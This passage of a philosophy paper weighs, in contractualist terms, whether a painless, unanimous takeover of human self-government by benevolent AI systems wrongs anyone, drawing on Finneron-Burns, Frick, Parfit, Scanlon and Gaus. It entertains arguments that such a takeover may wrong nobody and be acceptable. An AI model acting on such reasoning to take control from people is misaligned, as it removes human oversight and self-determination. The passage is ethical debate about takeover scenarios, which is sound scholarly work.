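Finneron-Burns and Frick represent the two main responses to this problem. In "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four reasons a follower of Scanlon might give against extinction. Very many happy people would never exist, and the world would lose its only known intelligent life, along with civilisation and any further progress. Existing people might also suffer pain or early death, and they might suffer psychologically, for example from despair at having no successors.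 On this theory, only personal reasons can make extinction wrong, and only the harms to existing people are personal reasons. This excludes much of what other philosophers find terrible about extinction.

Her model applies easily to the painless takeover, which involves no pain or early death. That leaves only harms such as fear, humiliation and the collapse of people's projects, along with the other complaints we have considered. Once all of these are answered, the takeover wrongs nobody. A contractualist who accepts this conclusion about extinction has no obvious reason to reject it about a takeover, in which everyone survives.

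Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. The first is that we should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. This would be a poor basis for objecting to the takeover, because AI systems might support a larger and happier population than humans could. Frick favours the second reason, which is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. We respond properly to such value by sustaining the thing that has it. Frick thinks this explains why we should want humanity to last without also wanting as many people as possible.

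Finneron-Burns replies that the explanation works for the value of human beings but not for the value of humanity. We can cherish the Great Sphinx without wanting more sphinxes, she says, but people die, so humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old. Anyone who values the forest is therefore committed to planting at least some new trees. Her objection doesn't undermine applying Frick's idea to the takeover, because the takeover doesn't stop anyone from having children. People are thriving, and the question is whether it matters that somebody else now controls humanity.

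Losing collective self-determination may not matter much on Frick's account of what is special about humanity. He mentions our capacities for complex language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our ability to produce and appreciate art, music and science, and our sense of history. People keep all of these in the painless takeover. Frick adds that we have reason to ensure that humanity survives "in a flourishing state", but people under benevolent AI rule might seem to flourish. His list is open-ended, so he could add self-government to it. But he would then need to explain why it belongs there, and the value of humanity's survival does not explain that.

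Finneron-Burns's own definition of humanity has a similar gap. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends if a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, or if everyone lives a wretched life under a totalitarian world government. In the second case the wretchedness ends humanity, so humanity would continue under a kind world government that nobody could remove, whether humans or AI systems ran it. Neither model therefore implies that losing self-government is a loss in itself. To defend that claim, we have to look at what self-government adds.

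### What could be valuable about governing ourselves

We might value self-government because of what people achieve by it. Finneron-Burns quotes Parfit on a group of thinkers who hold that the worst thing about extinction would be losing what people might still achieve in art, in science and in making the whole world just. Scientific discoveries don't seem to depend on who is in charge. A cure for malaria would be as good a cure if an AI system had found it. Moral progress may be different. If the people of a country abolish slavery because they have come to see that it is wrong, they achieve something that they would not if a kindly emperor abolished it for them, though the slaves would be equally free. The emperor's subjects might also change their minds about slavery, but its abolition would not depend on their doing so. On this view, when human beings slowly learn to treat each other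 justly, and act on what they learn, they achieve something good that AI rulers cannot supply by making the world just.

This is a plausible case for the impersonal value of human self-government, but people learn from their mistakes at the expense of whoever suffers from them. Nobody should have postponed abolition by even a year so that slave-owners could work out for themselves that slavery was wrong. If AI rulers could end persecution sooner than people would, the value of people ending it themselves would be a weak reason to wait.

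Another possibility is that it matters who holds power, and it should be us. Some philosophers would see no loss if machines took over humanity's achievements. Finneron-Burns cites Nick Bostrom, who defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Toby Ord, who would count any new kind of moral agent that we create as part of humanity. If the AI systems are moral agents, then under Ord's definition humanity has not lost control. Some of its newest members have taken control from the rest, which looks more like a coup. Finneron-Burns draws on Bernard Williams to resist such views. She suggests that it might not matter from the point of view of the cosmos whether the achievements are made by humans or robots, but it may matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

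A reason based on kinship is not a complaint, because it doesn't depend on how the takeover affects anyone's life. It is impersonal in Scanlon's sense, even though only human beings have it. So the engineers who build the AI systems would have a reason to avoid the takeover that the systems themselves might lack, just as a daughter has more reason than a stranger to keep a family house in the family.

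The two possibilities lead to different judgments of the woman who rules the world permanently with the help of obedient AI systems. If we value kinship, her rule might be better than rule by the AI systems, because a human being is in charge. If we value people's learning to govern themselves justly, her rule is no better than theirs, because at most one person would learn much.

### What an impersonal reason can do

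An impersonal reason against a takeover matters even if the takeover is unanimous and wrongs nobody, because each person still has to decide whether to consent when the AI systems ask her. Her right to consent doesn't settle whether she should. She might conclude that she has nothing to fear and little to lose, but refuse because it would be a pity for human beings to stop deciding things. If everybody consents, we can say that they all had a good reason to refuse and that none of them wronged the others.

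It is harder to say whether people may act on an impersonal reason at somebody else's expense. Suppose that the thousand patients, who need the AI systems' cure, can reasonably reject a principle that forbids the takeover. Parfit describes a version of contractualism on which an act that wrongs people may still be justified if it prevents things from going much worse. Someone who adopted it could claim that preventing the takeover wrongs the patients but is justified. Parfit himself would rather drop the impersonalist restriction. He says this would make little difference to much of contractualist reasoning, because most bad outcomes are bad for people, who can already complain of them. Dropping the restriction may make a large difference in the case of the takeover.

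On either version, a patient would have to stay ill for the sake of something that need not benefit any particular person. She may agree that human self-government is valuable and still ask why she should suffer for it. Perhaps she should accept a small burden, as taxpayers do when a government protects an ancient forest that few of them will visit, but it is much harder to believe that she should endure years of pain.

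Scanlon discusses another theory in the contractualist family, Gerald Gaus's, which gives impersonal beliefs a larger role. Gaus holds that a moral rule is justified only if each person has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. Those standards can include any intelligible moral views, so a person may support a ban on the takeover simply because she believes that humans ought to govern themselves. But Scanlon points out that if even one person thinks certain others don't deserve help, Gaus's theory rules out a requirement to help them. Similarly, one person who saw no value in human self-government, and had no other reason to want a ban, could prevent any moral rule against the takeover.

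### Whether the feeling is reliable

A reductionist, who thinks that individual complaints explain everything that is wrong with the takeover, can reply that premise 2 rests on a feeling we shouldn't trust. We learned to condemn the end of self-government from conquests, coups and colonies, in which many people had serious complaints. Scanlon says that even firmly held judgements can turn out to hold only under certain conditions, or only if we neglect certain factors. Our judgement about self-government may be correct for every past case and still be no evidence about one in which nobody objects. We also find such a case hard to imagine, because even when we are told that 8 billion people freely agreed, we still suspect that somebody tricked them.

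The way people talk about humanity may add to the feeling. Finneron-Burns notices that Ord writes of extinction destroying "our future" and "our potential". When she wrote the paper she was forty, expected to live about another forty-three years, and thought she was unlikely to make a scientific discovery or perform at the Royal Opera House. Yet Ord's "our" includes her, and a person who reads that AI systems have taken away our future may likewise feel that she has lost something immense, when her own part in it was modest.

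This reply is strongest against the claim that the unanimous takeover wrongs somebody. The sense of a wrong grew much weaker when we removed the descendants, as we should expect if it was a response to their complaints. People who still think there is a wrong also have to say whom the takeover wrongs. If they say humanity, they have to accept that humanity has a claim that no human being wants pressed.

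But the reductionist depends on imagined cases too. If we can't be trusted to imagine 8 billion free decisions, we can't put much weight on our calm reaction to the people who live for a thousand years under AI rule. The reply also does less to undermine the belief that the takeover would be regrettable. Someone who refuses her consent because she thinks human beings should go on making their own decisions, mistakes included, may have fully understood the offer. She and the reductionist disagree about what is worth keeping. Telling her that intuitions about strange cases are unreliable doesn't settle this, since she would also think a village should keep making its own decisions rather than vote to hand its affairs to a wise and incorruptible landlord.
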